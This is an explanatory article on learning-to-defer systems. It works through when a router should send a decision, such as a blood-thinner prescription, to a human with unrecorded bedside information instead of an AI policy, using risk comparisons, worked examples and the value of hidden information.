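# When to route a decision to a human: comparing human risk under hidden information with the risk of an AI policy

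## The routing problem and the terms it needs

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems in which an artificial intelligence (AI) program decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and moderators screen the others. Every such system needs a rule for choosing which cases go to the person. A rule that hands over whatever the program is unsure about ignores how well the person would do on those cases. The person may do well because he or she knows something about the case that never reached the program, and no confidence score reflects that knowledge.

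*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) opens with a medical example of this. A physician can use what she notices at the bedside and what the patient tells her about his lifestyle, much of which never enters the health record. An AI system that chooses treatments has only the health record.

Suppose the patient has an irregular heartbeat and the choice is whether to prescribe a blood thinner, which lowers the chance of a stroke but raises the chance of a serious bleed. The record holds his age, blood pressure, kidney tests and earlier diagnoses. The physician spends twenty minutes with him and learns things that are not in the record. He has bruises on his forearms, drinks more than he told the nurse, lives alone and loses track of his pills.

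Part of the system must choose, before those twenty minutes, whether the physician or the AI will decide. It cannot wait for the bedside facts, because collecting them uses the physician time that the system is meant to save. So it works from the record, just as the AI does, and has no grounds for treating two patients with identical records differently, even if one of them is covered in bruises. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the hard part of the task is identifying when to defer without access to what the expert knows.

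After that choice, whoever has the case decides alone. The physician does not see a suggestion from the AI, and the AI does not receive the physician's notes. Other arrangements are possible, but *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people who get an AI's answer as a second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong.

### The terms

An *instance* is one case that needs a decision, here one patient. The *recorded features*, X, are all the information the AI system has about the instance. The *hidden information*, U, is what the human can see about the instance but the AI system cannot, because nobody recorded it. Here, U includes the bruises, which the physician can plainly see. U may not be useful, and the human may misread it.

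An *action*, written A, is what the decision-maker does, such as prescribing or not prescribing a drug, or offering a loan at some interest rate. *Risk* is expected loss. Suppose a stroke or a serious bleed within a year counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0. If 7 in 100 patients with a given record would suffer one or the other without the drug and 5 in 100 with it, not prescribing has a risk of 0.07 and prescribing has a risk of 0.05. Lower risk is better, and a negative risk is an expected gain. For example, a lender who measures loss in money has a negative risk on a loan that should turn a profit. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) uses rewards instead, where higher is better. Reversing the sign converts rewards to losses.

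A policy is a way of choosing actions. The *AI policy* is a rule that chooses from the recorded features alone. The *human policy* is how the human actually chooses, given both the recorded features and the hidden information, so it includes the effects of habit, fatigue and prejudice as well as skill. The human policy would look partly random to someone who saw only the records, because two patients with the same record can get different prescriptions for reasons that the doctor saw but the record doesn't include.

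The *router* is the rule that sends each instance to the human or to the AI, using only X. The *handling cost*, written C, is the cost of having a human decide the instance. It can vary with the recorded features, since a patient with a long history may take longer to see. It must be in the same units as risk so that the two can be added. In the example, a handling cost of 0.01 means that the hospital treats a hundred consultations as equivalent to one stroke or bleed. A hospital with a limited number of physicians already makes some trade-off of this kind, even if it is uncomfortable to write down. Gao and colleagues allow a cost of zero for settings where only the quality of the decision counts. Mozannar and colleagues describe another way to handle scarcity, which is to cap the share of instances that go to the human.

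### Potential outcomes, and why an action is not a label

Judging whether one action is better than another for a patient requires comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. Statisticians call the outcomes in these futures *potential outcomes*. Let A be 1 if the patient gets the drug and 0 if not. Then Y(1) is the loss he would suffer with the drug, and Y(0) is the loss he would suffer without it. Both are defined for the same patient at the same moment, and the drug's effect on him is Y(1) − Y(0). With more than two actions, each action *a* has its own Y(*a*).

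Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, set out how the potential outcomes relate to the outcome that somebody eventually observes:

Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

If the patient gets the drug, the second term is zero and no later test can reveal Y(0). Palomba and colleagues trace the notation to Neyman in 1923 and Rubin in 1974, and trace the name for this difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", to Holland in 1986. The notation also assumes that one instance's outcome does not depend on the action taken for another. This assumption would fail if treating one patient used up the last bed on the ward.

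This problem doesn't arise in much of the work on deferral, because that work deals with labels. Mozannar and colleagues use the example of diagnosing pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Whether the patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what anyone says about the film, and a consensus of three or more other radiologists can stand in for the truth. With that label, a researcher can score both the program's answer and the radiologist's answer on every film in the collection.

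A treatment decision has no such answer key. The record shows that the physician prescribed the blood thinner and that the patient had a bleed, but not how the patient would have fared without the drug. Gao and colleagues make the same point about small loans, where the past data may contain the profit or loss at the interest rate the lender offered, but not at any other rate. In *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), Ghoummaid and Shalit describe this as a causal problem "where labels do not exist".

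Choosing between actions requires an estimate of the loss under each one, which even an accurate forecast does not provide. Two patients can have the same chance of a stroke while the drug protects one of them well and the other hardly at all, so the best action can differ even when the forecast is the same. For an AI policy that would have withheld the drug from the patient who bled, the estimate has to come from other patients who went without it. Physicians chose those patients, possibly for reasons that are not in the record, and such reasons can cause a bias known as hidden confounding.

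The router's own choice has the same structure. Palomba and colleagues treat handing the case to the human as the action, and the two potential outcomes are whether the human's prediction is correct and whether the program's is. In prediction tasks we can sometimes observe both, because running the program on a case that a human has already handled is often easy and harmless. But nobody can treat the same patient twice to find out whether the physician or the AI would have done better.

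### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides it

The idea that a program might decline a case came before the question of who should take it over. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject an input, and a general relation between its error and rejection rates. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule as rejecting an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is relative to an error. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the program should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure.

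*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the large literature that followed. It distinguishes rejections for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and target, from rejections for novelty, where an input is too unlike the training data. In the basic version of the reject option, each rejected case adds a fixed penalty, and the calculation leaves out what happens to the case afterward.

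In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) brought the human decision-maker back into the problem and proposed the name "learning to defer". They replaced the fixed penalty for rejecting an instance with the decision-maker's actual loss on that instance. The older reject option is then the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every instance. They give the example of a program that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. Under a reject option, it passes these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence.

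The idea that the human may know more than the model predates the most recent papers. Madras and colleagues gave the decision-maker auxiliary data that the model does not get. Mozannar and Sontag, who trained a classifier together with a "rejector" that chooses between classifier and expert, noted that the expert may have side-information even when data and model capacity are no concern, for instance because of privacy restrictions. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) made the gap explicit in the training data, which contain the recorded features, the human's prediction and the true label, but not the information that the human used. This omission does fairly little harm as long as there is a label, because one can still check the human's prediction against the label without knowing what information the human used.

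The harm arises when deferral is applied to actions. Gao and co-workers made this extension first in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) and then in the 2023 paper on complementary policies. "Bandit feedback" means data that give the reward of the chosen action only. In the 2023 paper, they assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the human's choice and the reward, so that they can estimate from past records how an AI policy would have performed. That assumption fails in the example whenever the physician acts on a bruise.

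Gao and Yin dropped it. Their contribution is therefore to combine a human with private information, a choice among actions, and past data that lack both the private information and the outcomes of the actions not taken. Their preprint dates from 2023, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in April 2025. Others are still working on the problem, including Li, Liu and colleagues in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (2026).

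These papers use different names for the same parts. The most confusing term is "policy", because Palomba and colleagues call the router the "policy function".

| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Recorded features (X) | features, covariates |
| Hidden information (U) | auxiliary data (Madras and colleagues); side-information (Mozannar and Sontag) |
| AI policy | algorithmic policy (Gao and colleagues); in prediction tasks, classifier or predictor |
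| Human policy | behavior policy or logging policy (Gao and colleagues); in prediction tasks, the expert's or decision-maker's prediction |
| Router | PASS indicator (Madras and colleagues); rejector (Mozannar and Sontag); policy function (Palomba and colleagues) |
| Handling cost (C) | human cost (Gao and colleagues); cost of querying the expert (Mozannar and Sontag) |

Three questions remain. The first is what the router should compare when it has only X but the physician will see more, which a theorem in Gao and Yin's paper addresses. The second is why the physician's advantage can last even though hospitals collect more data every year and models improve. The third is what human judgement is worth in such a system if the advantage does last, given that the physician's time costs the same whether she uses the information from the bruises well or badly.

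## The decision rule and what it compares

Gao and Yin answer the routing question by comparing average losses over all the instances that share the same recorded features. The router should choose the human when the average loss the human would incur, plus the handling cost, is lower than the AI policy's average loss.

### The theorem and its proof

Let *x* stand for one particular record, such as one combination of age, blood pressure, kidney tests and earlier diagnoses. The human's risk on instances with this record is

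h(x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · Σₐ P(human chooses a | x, u) · E[Y(a) | x, u]

E[Y(a) | x, u] is the expected loss from action *a* for a patient with record *x* and hidden information *u*. The inner sum averages over the physician's choices, because she may prescribe for one bruised patient and not for another. The outer sum averages over the hidden information, because patients with the same record differ in what she will find.

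Gao and Yin assume that X and U together contain everything that influences both the human's choice and the outcome. Anything else that sways the physician, such as her mood, is then unrelated to how the patient would fare under either action. This assumption is needed to multiply the chance of a choice by its expected loss.

The AI policy's risk is simpler, because the policy cannot respond to U:

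m(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) · E[Y(a) | x]

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*, and E[Y(a) | x] is the expected loss if every patient with this record got that action, bruised or not. The theorem, which is Theorem 3 in the paper, says to send the instance to the human when

h(x) + C(x) < m(x)

For the proof, let φ(x) be the probability that the router sends an instance with record *x* to the human, and let p(x) be the share of instances with that record. The total risk of the system is

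Σₓ p(x) · { φ(x) · [h(x) + C(x)] + [1 − φ(x)] · m(x) }

Each record contributes one term to this sum, and φ(x) occurs only in the term for *x*, so minimising each term separately minimises the whole sum. The expression inside the braces is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, which is lowest when all the weight is on the smaller number. So φ(x) should be 1 when h(x) + C(x) is smaller and 0 when m(x) is smaller. If they are equal, either choice is optimal.

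The proof in the paper's appendix, under the heading "Theorem 4", starts from a slightly longer expression that also subtracts the risk of a baseline policy, such as never treating anyone, because Gao and Yin measure improvement over that baseline. The baseline risk doesn't depend on the router, so this term drops out. The proof is short largely because it takes both risks as known. Estimating them from past decisions is much harder.

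The difference m(x) − h(x) − C(x) is the *net gain* from routing an instance with record *x* to the human. It is an average, and the gain for many individual patients will be quite different. For example, the record of the patient with the irregular heartbeat implies a risk of 0.07 without the blood thinner and 0.05 with it. Suppose one in five patients with this record has hidden signs of a bleeding tendency. The drug raises their risk from 0.07 to 0.13 and lowers the risk for the rest from 0.07 to 0.03. The averages are still 0.07 and 0.05, so the AI policy prescribes the drug to everyone with this record.

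A physician who always spots the signs withholds the drug from one patient in five and has a risk of 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.038. Adding a handling cost of 0.01 brings her total to 0.048, just below the policy's 0.05, so the router should send her all the patients with this record. The consultation changes nothing for four out of five of them. Sending only the patients with signs would be better, but the router cannot identify them. If the physician misses the signs in a quarter of the patients who have them, her risk rises to 0.041 and her total to 0.051. The router should then keep all patients with this record with the AI, including those whose signs she would have caught.

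### A worked example with one record

Gao and Yin illustrate the rule with a minimal example. Every instance has the same record, so X does not help choose an action. U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there are two actions. The risks are negative, so they are expected gains.

| | Risk if U = 1 | Risk if U = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Always action 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
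| Human who picks the right action with probability q | −2q | −q | −1.5q |

An AI policy can only choose a fixed probability *p* of taking action 1. Its risk is −p − 0.5(1 − p), or −0.5 − 0.5p, which is lowest at p = 1. The best AI policy therefore always takes action 1 and has a risk of −1.

The right action is action 1 when U is 1 and action 0 when U is 0. A human who picks the right action with probability *q* in either state has a risk of −2q half the time and −q the other half, which averages −1.5q. With no handling cost, routing is better when −1.5q is below −1, or equivalently when *q* is above 2/3. With a handling cost of C, *q* must be above (2/3)(1 + C). At q = 0.8 the human's risk is −1.2, so routing is better if C is below 0.2. Even a human who is always right is worth consulting only if C is below 0.5.

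Humans with *q* between 1/2 and 2/3 use the hidden information, since someone who guessed would be right half the time, but they don't use it well enough to offset the policy's advantage. At *q* = 0.6, the human's risk is −0.9, and the router should leave every instance with the AI.

The theorem applies to whatever AI policy is in use, even if it isn't the best one. A human needs only a *q* above 1/3 to do better than a badly trained policy that always takes action 0, and even guessing is an improvement on that policy.

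Gao and Yin comment that the system should always send an instance to the human when the human can use U to do better than the best possible decision from X alone. This is strictly true only if the handling cost is zero. A human with q = 0.8 beats the best AI policy by 0.2, but if the handling cost is 0.3, then by the theorem the system should use the AI.

### The older rule for labels

Prediction tasks have a rule of the same form. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers whenever the expert's probability of being right, given the recorded features, is at least the probability of the most likely label. This is called the Bayes rule of learning to defer because it is the rule one would follow if one knew all the probabilities. It follows from the routing theorem when a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. The expert's risk is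 then 1 minus the probability that she is right, the best classifier's risk is 1 minus the probability of the most likely label, and C is zero.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger and more expensive one that takes the place of the human. The optimal rule defers when the larger model's probability of being right exceeds the small model's by more than the cost of deferring. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any loss function, which defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost.

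So the form of the comparison predates Gao and Yin. In their setting, though, the comparison is between the consequences of actions, and some mistakes can be worse than others.

The difference in size matters even in the one-record example. The AI policy there picks the right action half the time. A human with q = 0.6 is right more often, so a rule that counted correct answers would choose her. But her risk is higher, because the policy never misses the action worth 2.

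A human's risk also depends on which mistakes they make. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time when U is 1 but only 30 per cent of the time when U is 0 is right 60 per cent of the time overall, and their risk of −1.05 is low enough to beat the policy. Someone who is right 50 per cent of the time when U is 1 and 90 per cent of the time when U is 0 is right more often, at 70 per cent overall, but their risk of −0.95 is not low enough to beat the policy.

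When a router gets the comparison wrong on a record, its expected loss rises by exactly the difference between the two sides of the comparison. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove this for cascades, and the same argument applies here. In the example, sending instances to a human with q = 0.65 raises expected loss by only 0.025 per instance, so small estimation errors near the break-even point do little damage.

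### Why the AI's uncertainty is not enough

A router that uses only the AI's confidence leaves h(x) out of the comparison. It therefore sends the same cases to a human no matter which human will receive them, as the reject option does.

Suppose the task is to predict which way up a fair coin has landed under a cup. The AI is 50 per cent sure, which is the least sure it can be with two possible answers, so any confidence rule that routes some decisions will route this one. If the human hasn't looked under the cup, she will also be right half the time, and routing adds C without improving accuracy. If she has looked, she will always be right, and routing is worthwhile if C is below 0.5. The correct routing decision therefore depends on whether she has looked, which doesn't affect the AI's uncertainty.

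The coin that nobody has seen is an extreme case of what Jitkrittum and colleagues call label noise. When the labels of some inputs are random, both models perform at chance on them, so a confidence rule sends those inputs to the second model for no benefit. They describe a similar failure when the second model is a specialist, as with the doctor who is even worse than the program at non-pigmented melanomas.

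Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if ranking instances by the first model's probability of being right produces the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. The two rankings agree when the second decision-maker is equally accurate on every instance. They also report that confidence-based deferral often works remarkably well in practice. There is less reason to expect this when the human has hidden information, because that information can be useful for some records and worthless for others, in a pattern unrelated to the AI's confidence.

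High confidence doesn't guarantee that the AI should keep a case, either. In the one-record example, if the designers of the AI policy knew every number in the table exactly, they would be certain that action 1 is the better choice for this record, but a human with q = 0.8 would still do better.

### Several humans

When several humans are available, the router adds each person's risk and cost and picks the lowest total, counting the AI as one more candidate. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) derived this rule for labels, without costs. In the one-record example, suppose three people are available. One has q = 0.6 and costs nothing, another has q = 0.8 and costs 0.05, and a senior specialist has q = 0.9 and costs 0.3. Their totals are −0.9, −1.15 and −1.05, against −1 for the AI. The instance should go to the person with q = 0.8, even though the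 specialist is better at the job.

People can differ in what they find out as well as in how well they judge it, as when one loan officer visits applicants and another works from the file. Gao and Yin allow for this by giving each person a separate confounding bound, which limits how far hidden information may shift that person's choices. In their simulations with people who differed in this way, a router that chose a particular person did better than one that only chose between the AI and a randomly picked person.

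The rule is easy to state for many experts but hard to train. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual training method, which scores the labels and the experts on one shared scale, gives too much weight to cases that most experts get right. If six of eight experts are right about a case, it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. These tend to be easy cases, where the choice of expert hardly matters. One fix rewards only one correct expert per case, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts and can suppress a rare specialist. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's probability of being right separately, and theirs was the only method in their comparison that stayed stable as they added experts. These results are all for tasks with labels.

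### Limited human time

Under the theorem, the physician may be the better choice for more patients than she has time to see. If every patient takes the same amount of time, the best plan is to rank patients by net gain and route them to her in that order until her time runs out or the net gain reaches zero.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) proposed a ranking of this kind in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. They treat human effort as a budget, score each case by the human's expected error minus the algorithm's, and give the cases with the highest scores to the algorithm. They tested this on photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The error rate was roughly 5.5 per cent when doctors assessed all the photographs, 4 per cent when the algorithm did, and roughly 3.5 per cent when the photographs were divided optimally between them.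 The algorithm made no errors on about 40 per cent of the photographs, which freed the doctors to give more opinions on the rest.

Raghu and colleagues also tried ranking cases by the algorithm's uncertainty alone. This improved on full automation, but separate predictors of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error did better, which supports keeping h(x) in the comparison. The experiment didn't test the effect of hidden information, because the doctors and the algorithm worked from the same photographs.

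A limit on human time works much like a higher handling cost. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any cap on the share of deferred cases leads to the same routing as some cost per deferral. If the last patient who fits into the physician's day has a net gain of 0.02, the hospital should act as if the handling cost of each consultation were 0.02 higher. When some cases take longer than others, the hospital should rank them by net gain per minute.

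Routing is more complicated when many instances share the same record. Suppose that the physicians can see 60 of every 100 patients, and that the record contains only an age group. The 40 patients over 75 would each gain 0.05 from being seen. The 30 between 60 and 75 and the 30 under 60 would each gain 0.04. A router that must treat identical records identically can take the over-75s for a total gain of 2.0, but the 20 remaining places are too few for either younger group. Taking both younger groups instead gives a total gain of 2.4. With more groups, finding the best combination becomes the knapsack problem, which has no known fast method for finding the exact answer in every case. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that deferral under a cap is in general this hard.

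Letting the router randomise avoids this problem. The router can then send all the over-75s to physicians and hold a lottery for the remaining 20 places, for a total gain of 2.8. This makes the best use of the physicians' time, though some people may dislike a lottery between patients with identical records. If nearly every record is unique, the groups are tiny and the problem mostly disappears.

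A cap on the average share also does not account for the order in which cases arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers experts with a queue, so the loss from deferring one more case depends on the current state of the system. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system has to learn what each person or model is good at while keeping each within a long-run limit.

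### Training the policy and the router together

The theorem takes the AI policy as given. Whether a team building both the policy and the router should choose them together depends on how flexible the policy is. If the policy can be any function of the record, the best policy takes the lowest-risk action for each record, whatever the router does. The team can therefore train the policy first and add the router later.

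Most policies come from a restricted class, such as the logistic models that Gao and Yin use in their experiments. Improving such a model for one kind of patient can make it worse for another. Training should focus on the cases that will not be routed to a human, but which cases those should be depends on how well the model performs on them.

In a simplified example, 60 of every 100 patients are old and need a drug, and 40 are young and should not have it. The model can only treat everybody or nobody. The physician makes mistakes with 10% of the old patients and 50% of the young ones. If the team chooses the model on its own, the best option is to treat everybody, which is wrong for 40 patients. If the team then adds a router, the old patients stay with the model and the young ones go to the physician, who makes 20 mistakes. If the team instead chooses the model and router together, the model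 treats nobody and keeps the young patients, while the physician sees the old ones and makes 6 mistakes.

Mozannar and Sontag simulated a less artificial version. The data had two groups, the expert was good at one of them, and the classifier and the router could each draw only one straight boundary. Over 200 trials, training the classifier and router together gave accuracy that was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than training a classifier and a model of the expert separately, then deferring to the expert when the expert model was more confident. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it reached 70 per cent accuracy, against 62 per cent for separate training.

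However, Soen and colleagues point out that retraining a large modern model can be prohibitively expensive. Much recent work therefore fixes the model and trains only the router, which is the situation the theorem describes. The loss from fixing the model should be smaller for a flexible model than for a simple one.

Even a fully flexible policy needs joint training if the system must meet a requirement that ties different records together, such as fairness between groups. Charusaie and Samadi stress that a fair classifier and a fair human can make an unfair system. In a test on hate-speech detection, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference in rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that deferred by comparing their confidence.

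### What the rule assumes

The formulas already rely on several assumptions. The outcome for one patient must not depend on what happens to another. Expected loss must be the only criterion, which excludes fairness requirements like the one above. The hidden information must be distributed as it was before. If a clinic starts recording alcohol use properly, part of U moves into X, and if it starts attracting sicker patients, the same record may go with worse bedside findings.

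The most doubtful assumption is that the human will decide the same way once routing begins. The estimate of h(x) comes from a period when the physician saw every patient. With the router running, she sees only the patients routed to her, perhaps in a different number and order, and knows that the AI handles the rest. If any of this changes how carefully she examines patients or how readily she prescribes, the estimate is out of date.

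Human performance changes even without a router. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83 per cent in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning. A drop of that size could easily reverse the routing decision for many records. Mou and colleagues also found nine people labelling CIFAR-10 images who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session.

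Their remedy lets the expert's probability of being right depend on time as well as on the record. The router estimates this probability from whether her recent answers were correct, which is known only for the cases it sent her. In tests, this method did better than a router that ignored time, but the experts were simulated, some with the accuracy curves of real annotators. The method also requires fairly quick feedback, and a physician may wait a year to learn whether a patient on a blood thinner had a bleed.

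If the human's performance depends on workload, the proof no longer holds. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), human accuracy changes with the number of cases the person has already handled. Each case the router sends to the human then changes h(x) for all later cases, so the router can no longer decide each case separately. For example, it may be better to leave a morning patient with a small positive net gain to the AI, so that the physician is less tired when she sees a patient who needs her more at noon.

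## Why unlimited data and stronger models can leave the human ahead

More data and stronger models lower the AI policy's risk, but only to a floor that depends on which features were recorded. A human who sees more than those features can stay below that floor, so routing some records to a human may remain useful however much the policy improves.

### The value of the hidden information

Let r(x) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve using only the recorded features, and r⁺(x) the lowest risk for a decision-maker who also knows the hidden information.

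r(x) = minₐ E[Y(a) | x]

r⁺(x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · minₐ E[Y(a) | x, u]

Both formulas take a minimum and an average, but in a different order. A decision-maker who can't see the hidden information *u* has to pick one action for everyone with record *x*, while one who can see it can pick an action for each value of *u*.

To prove that r⁺(x) is never above r(x), we compare it with the risk of giving any single action *a* to everyone with this record. For each value of *u*, the best action for that value has a risk no higher than that of *a*. Averaging over *u* gives r⁺(x) ≤ E[Y(a) | x]. This is true for every *a*, including the one with the lowest average risk, so r⁺(x) ≤ r(x).

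The difference, V(x) = r(x) − r⁺(x), is the *value of the hidden information*. For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, the best risk is 0.05 from the record alone and 0.038 for someone who always spots a bleeding tendency, so V is 0.012. In the one-record example, the best risks are −1 and −1.5, so V is 0.5.

Decision theorists have long known this result. I. J. Good, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), proved that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected utility of someone who then makes the best use of it. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treats the gain as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before acting. For patients with the irregular heartbeat and this record, a hundred consultations are worth at most the equivalent of preventing 1.2 strokes or bleeds, even if the physician never makes a mistake.

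David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Knowing X and U together is at least as good in this sense as knowing X alone, because one can ignore U. There is usually no such ranking between someone who knows only X and someone who knows only U, so which of them is better placed depends on the decision.

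### The rule in four terms

Real decision-makers may do worse than these best risks. The *human shortfall* is h(x) − r⁺(x), and the *AI shortfall* is m(x) − r(x). Neither can be negative. Substituting them into the routing rule h(x) + C(x) < m(x) and subtracting r⁺(x) from both sides gives

human shortfall + C(x) < V(x) + AI shortfall

In the one-record example, a human with q = 0.8 has a risk of −1.2 and a shortfall of 0.3, while the best AI policy has no shortfall. Routing is then better if 0.3 + C is below 0.5, so the handling cost C must be below 0.2, as before. For the physician who misses a quarter of the patients with a bleeding tendency, the sum is 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013, just above the value of 0.012, so the decisions about her patients again stay with the AI.

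The human shortfall also includes the loss from any information in the record that she fails to use. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, point out that machines can have private information too. An algorithm may have a patient's genome, which no human could read in full, or may detect patterns in an image that people cannot perceive. In the four-term rule, the genome and the image patterns are part of X, and a physician who can't use them has a larger shortfall.

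More data and larger models reduce only the AI shortfall. If the policy in the one-record example still has a shortfall of 0.1, the human with q = 0.8 is worth consulting at any handling cost below 0.3. As the policy improves, this limit falls to 0.2 but no lower, so the system would eventually stop consulting her if the handling cost were 0.25 but not if it were 0.15.

### Four reasons for a human advantage

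A human can be ahead because the designers of the AI policy had too few past cases, a problem that more cases of the same kind would fix. Suppose the designers want to know whether the blood thinner helps patients with the record above, whose risk is 0.07 without it and 0.05 with it. If they have data on 100 randomly assigned patients for each option, the drug will look harmful about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 patients for each option, it will look harmful less than 1% of the time.

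A *misspecified* model is one that cannot express the best rule, like the model in the earlier example that had to treat everybody or nobody. More cases don't help unless the model is also made more flexible, and a more flexible model needs enough data to train it. Gao and Yin identify misspecification as the main source of human advantage in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, which assumes no hidden confounding.

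Hidden confounding can make the wrong action look best in data on past decisions. Collecting more of the same data then only makes the designers more confident in the wrong answer. A randomised trial fixes this by assigning actions at random, though Gao and colleagues note that trial data can be costly and scarce.

Even a perfect trial can't make up for missing information. In the one-record example, a trial that recorded only X would correctly show that action 1 is better on average, but not which instances would do better with action 0. The only remedies are to record U or to give the instance to someone who can see U.

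| Reason for the human advantage | Term of the rule | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | AI shortfall | More cases with the same features |
| Misspecified model | AI shortfall | A more flexible model |
| Confounded data | AI shortfall | A randomised trial |
| Missing information | Value of the hidden information | Recording U |

Gao and Yin attribute the human advantage in their setting to "the unobserved confounder", which covers both confounded data and missing information. The same bruise can cause both problems by biasing the past records and giving the physician information that the AI lacks. A hospital that doesn't separate the two problems might run an expensive trial to remove the confounding and expect the physician's advantage to disappear, even though the AI would still lack that information.

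### When the hidden information is worth nothing

V can be zero even when a physician knows a lot that is not in the record. The simplest case is information unrelated to the outcome, such as which football team the patient supports.

Information can improve the forecast without improving the decision. Suppose one in five patients with the record above is frail in a way that only the physician can see. Frail patients have a risk of 0.15 without the drug and 0.11 with it, and the others have a risk of 0.05 without it and 0.035 with it. The averages are still 0.07 and 0.05. The physician can predict strokes and bleeds much better than the AI can, but the drug is the better choice for both groups. The lowest achievable risk is 0.05 with or without her knowledge, so V is zero. An experiment showing only that physicians forecast better than the AI would therefore not justify routing decisions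 to them.

V is also zero if the record already reveals the hidden information. If every patient with a bleeding tendency had a low platelet count on file and nobody else did, U would be the same for all patients with a given record. The average over *u* would then have only one term, and r⁺(x) would equal r(x). Any combination of columns that determines U has the same effect, even if no column records bruises.

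### More rows and more columns

Collecting more past cases does not change V, but recording another feature of each case can lower it, even if that feature is only a rough substitute for U.

Suppose the designers in the one-record example add a test result that matches U 90 per cent of the time. The best AI policy then takes action 1 when the test is positive and action 0 when it is negative, and its risk falls from −1 to −1.35. The value of the remaining hidden information falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The risk of the human with q = 0.8 is still −1.2. She was ahead of any AI policy that lacked the test, however many rows it was trained on, but she is behind the best policy that has it, whether the test is positive or negative.

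Models that accept images, speech and free text make new columns easier to add. Someone could photograph the patient's forearms in the waiting room, or let a language model read a transcript of his conversation with the nurse. The bruises and the drinking would then be part of X before any physician saw him. A transcript of the physician's own consultation would come too late, because the case would already have been routed to the physician.

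A model can fail to respond to a fact even when it is recorded. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the creativity of products, some of which had an extra sentence of context in their descriptions. The sentence shifted the human ratings but had little effect on the models'. Creativity has no answer key, so this doesn't show whose ratings were better. But if a model ignored a sentence that mattered for a treatment decision, the loss would count as AI shortfall, and a better model could remove it.

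How much of U will become part of X depends on why it is missing from the data. Bordt and von Luxburg mention information that is not yet in electronic form, such as parts of a patient's medical history. This part of U should shrink as hospitals digitise their files. They also argue that machine learning is moving into social settings where nobody can list all the relevant variables. A judge, for example, learns things from the trial and from dealing with the defendant that no form records. This part of U may not shrink much, because nobody can add a column for a fact they did not anticipate.

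### Context that a human can ask about

The usual example of an unlisted fact is a broken leg. A formula may predict well who will go to a movie this week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will make a better prediction about that person. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) begin with a version of this example from the surgeon Atul Gawande, then ask how much such facts are worth on average.

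An algorithm sees a large set of facts, which is the same for everyone. A human evaluator sees fewer facts but can choose them to suit the individual, for instance by asking one patient about sleep and another about money. The *value of context* is how much the person being evaluated gains when the human evaluator learns the most helpful facts about him, compared with learning only the standard ones. This gain can be large. For example, dizziness means something different in a patient who is fasting, and an algorithm with no input for fasting will evaluate it incorrectly.

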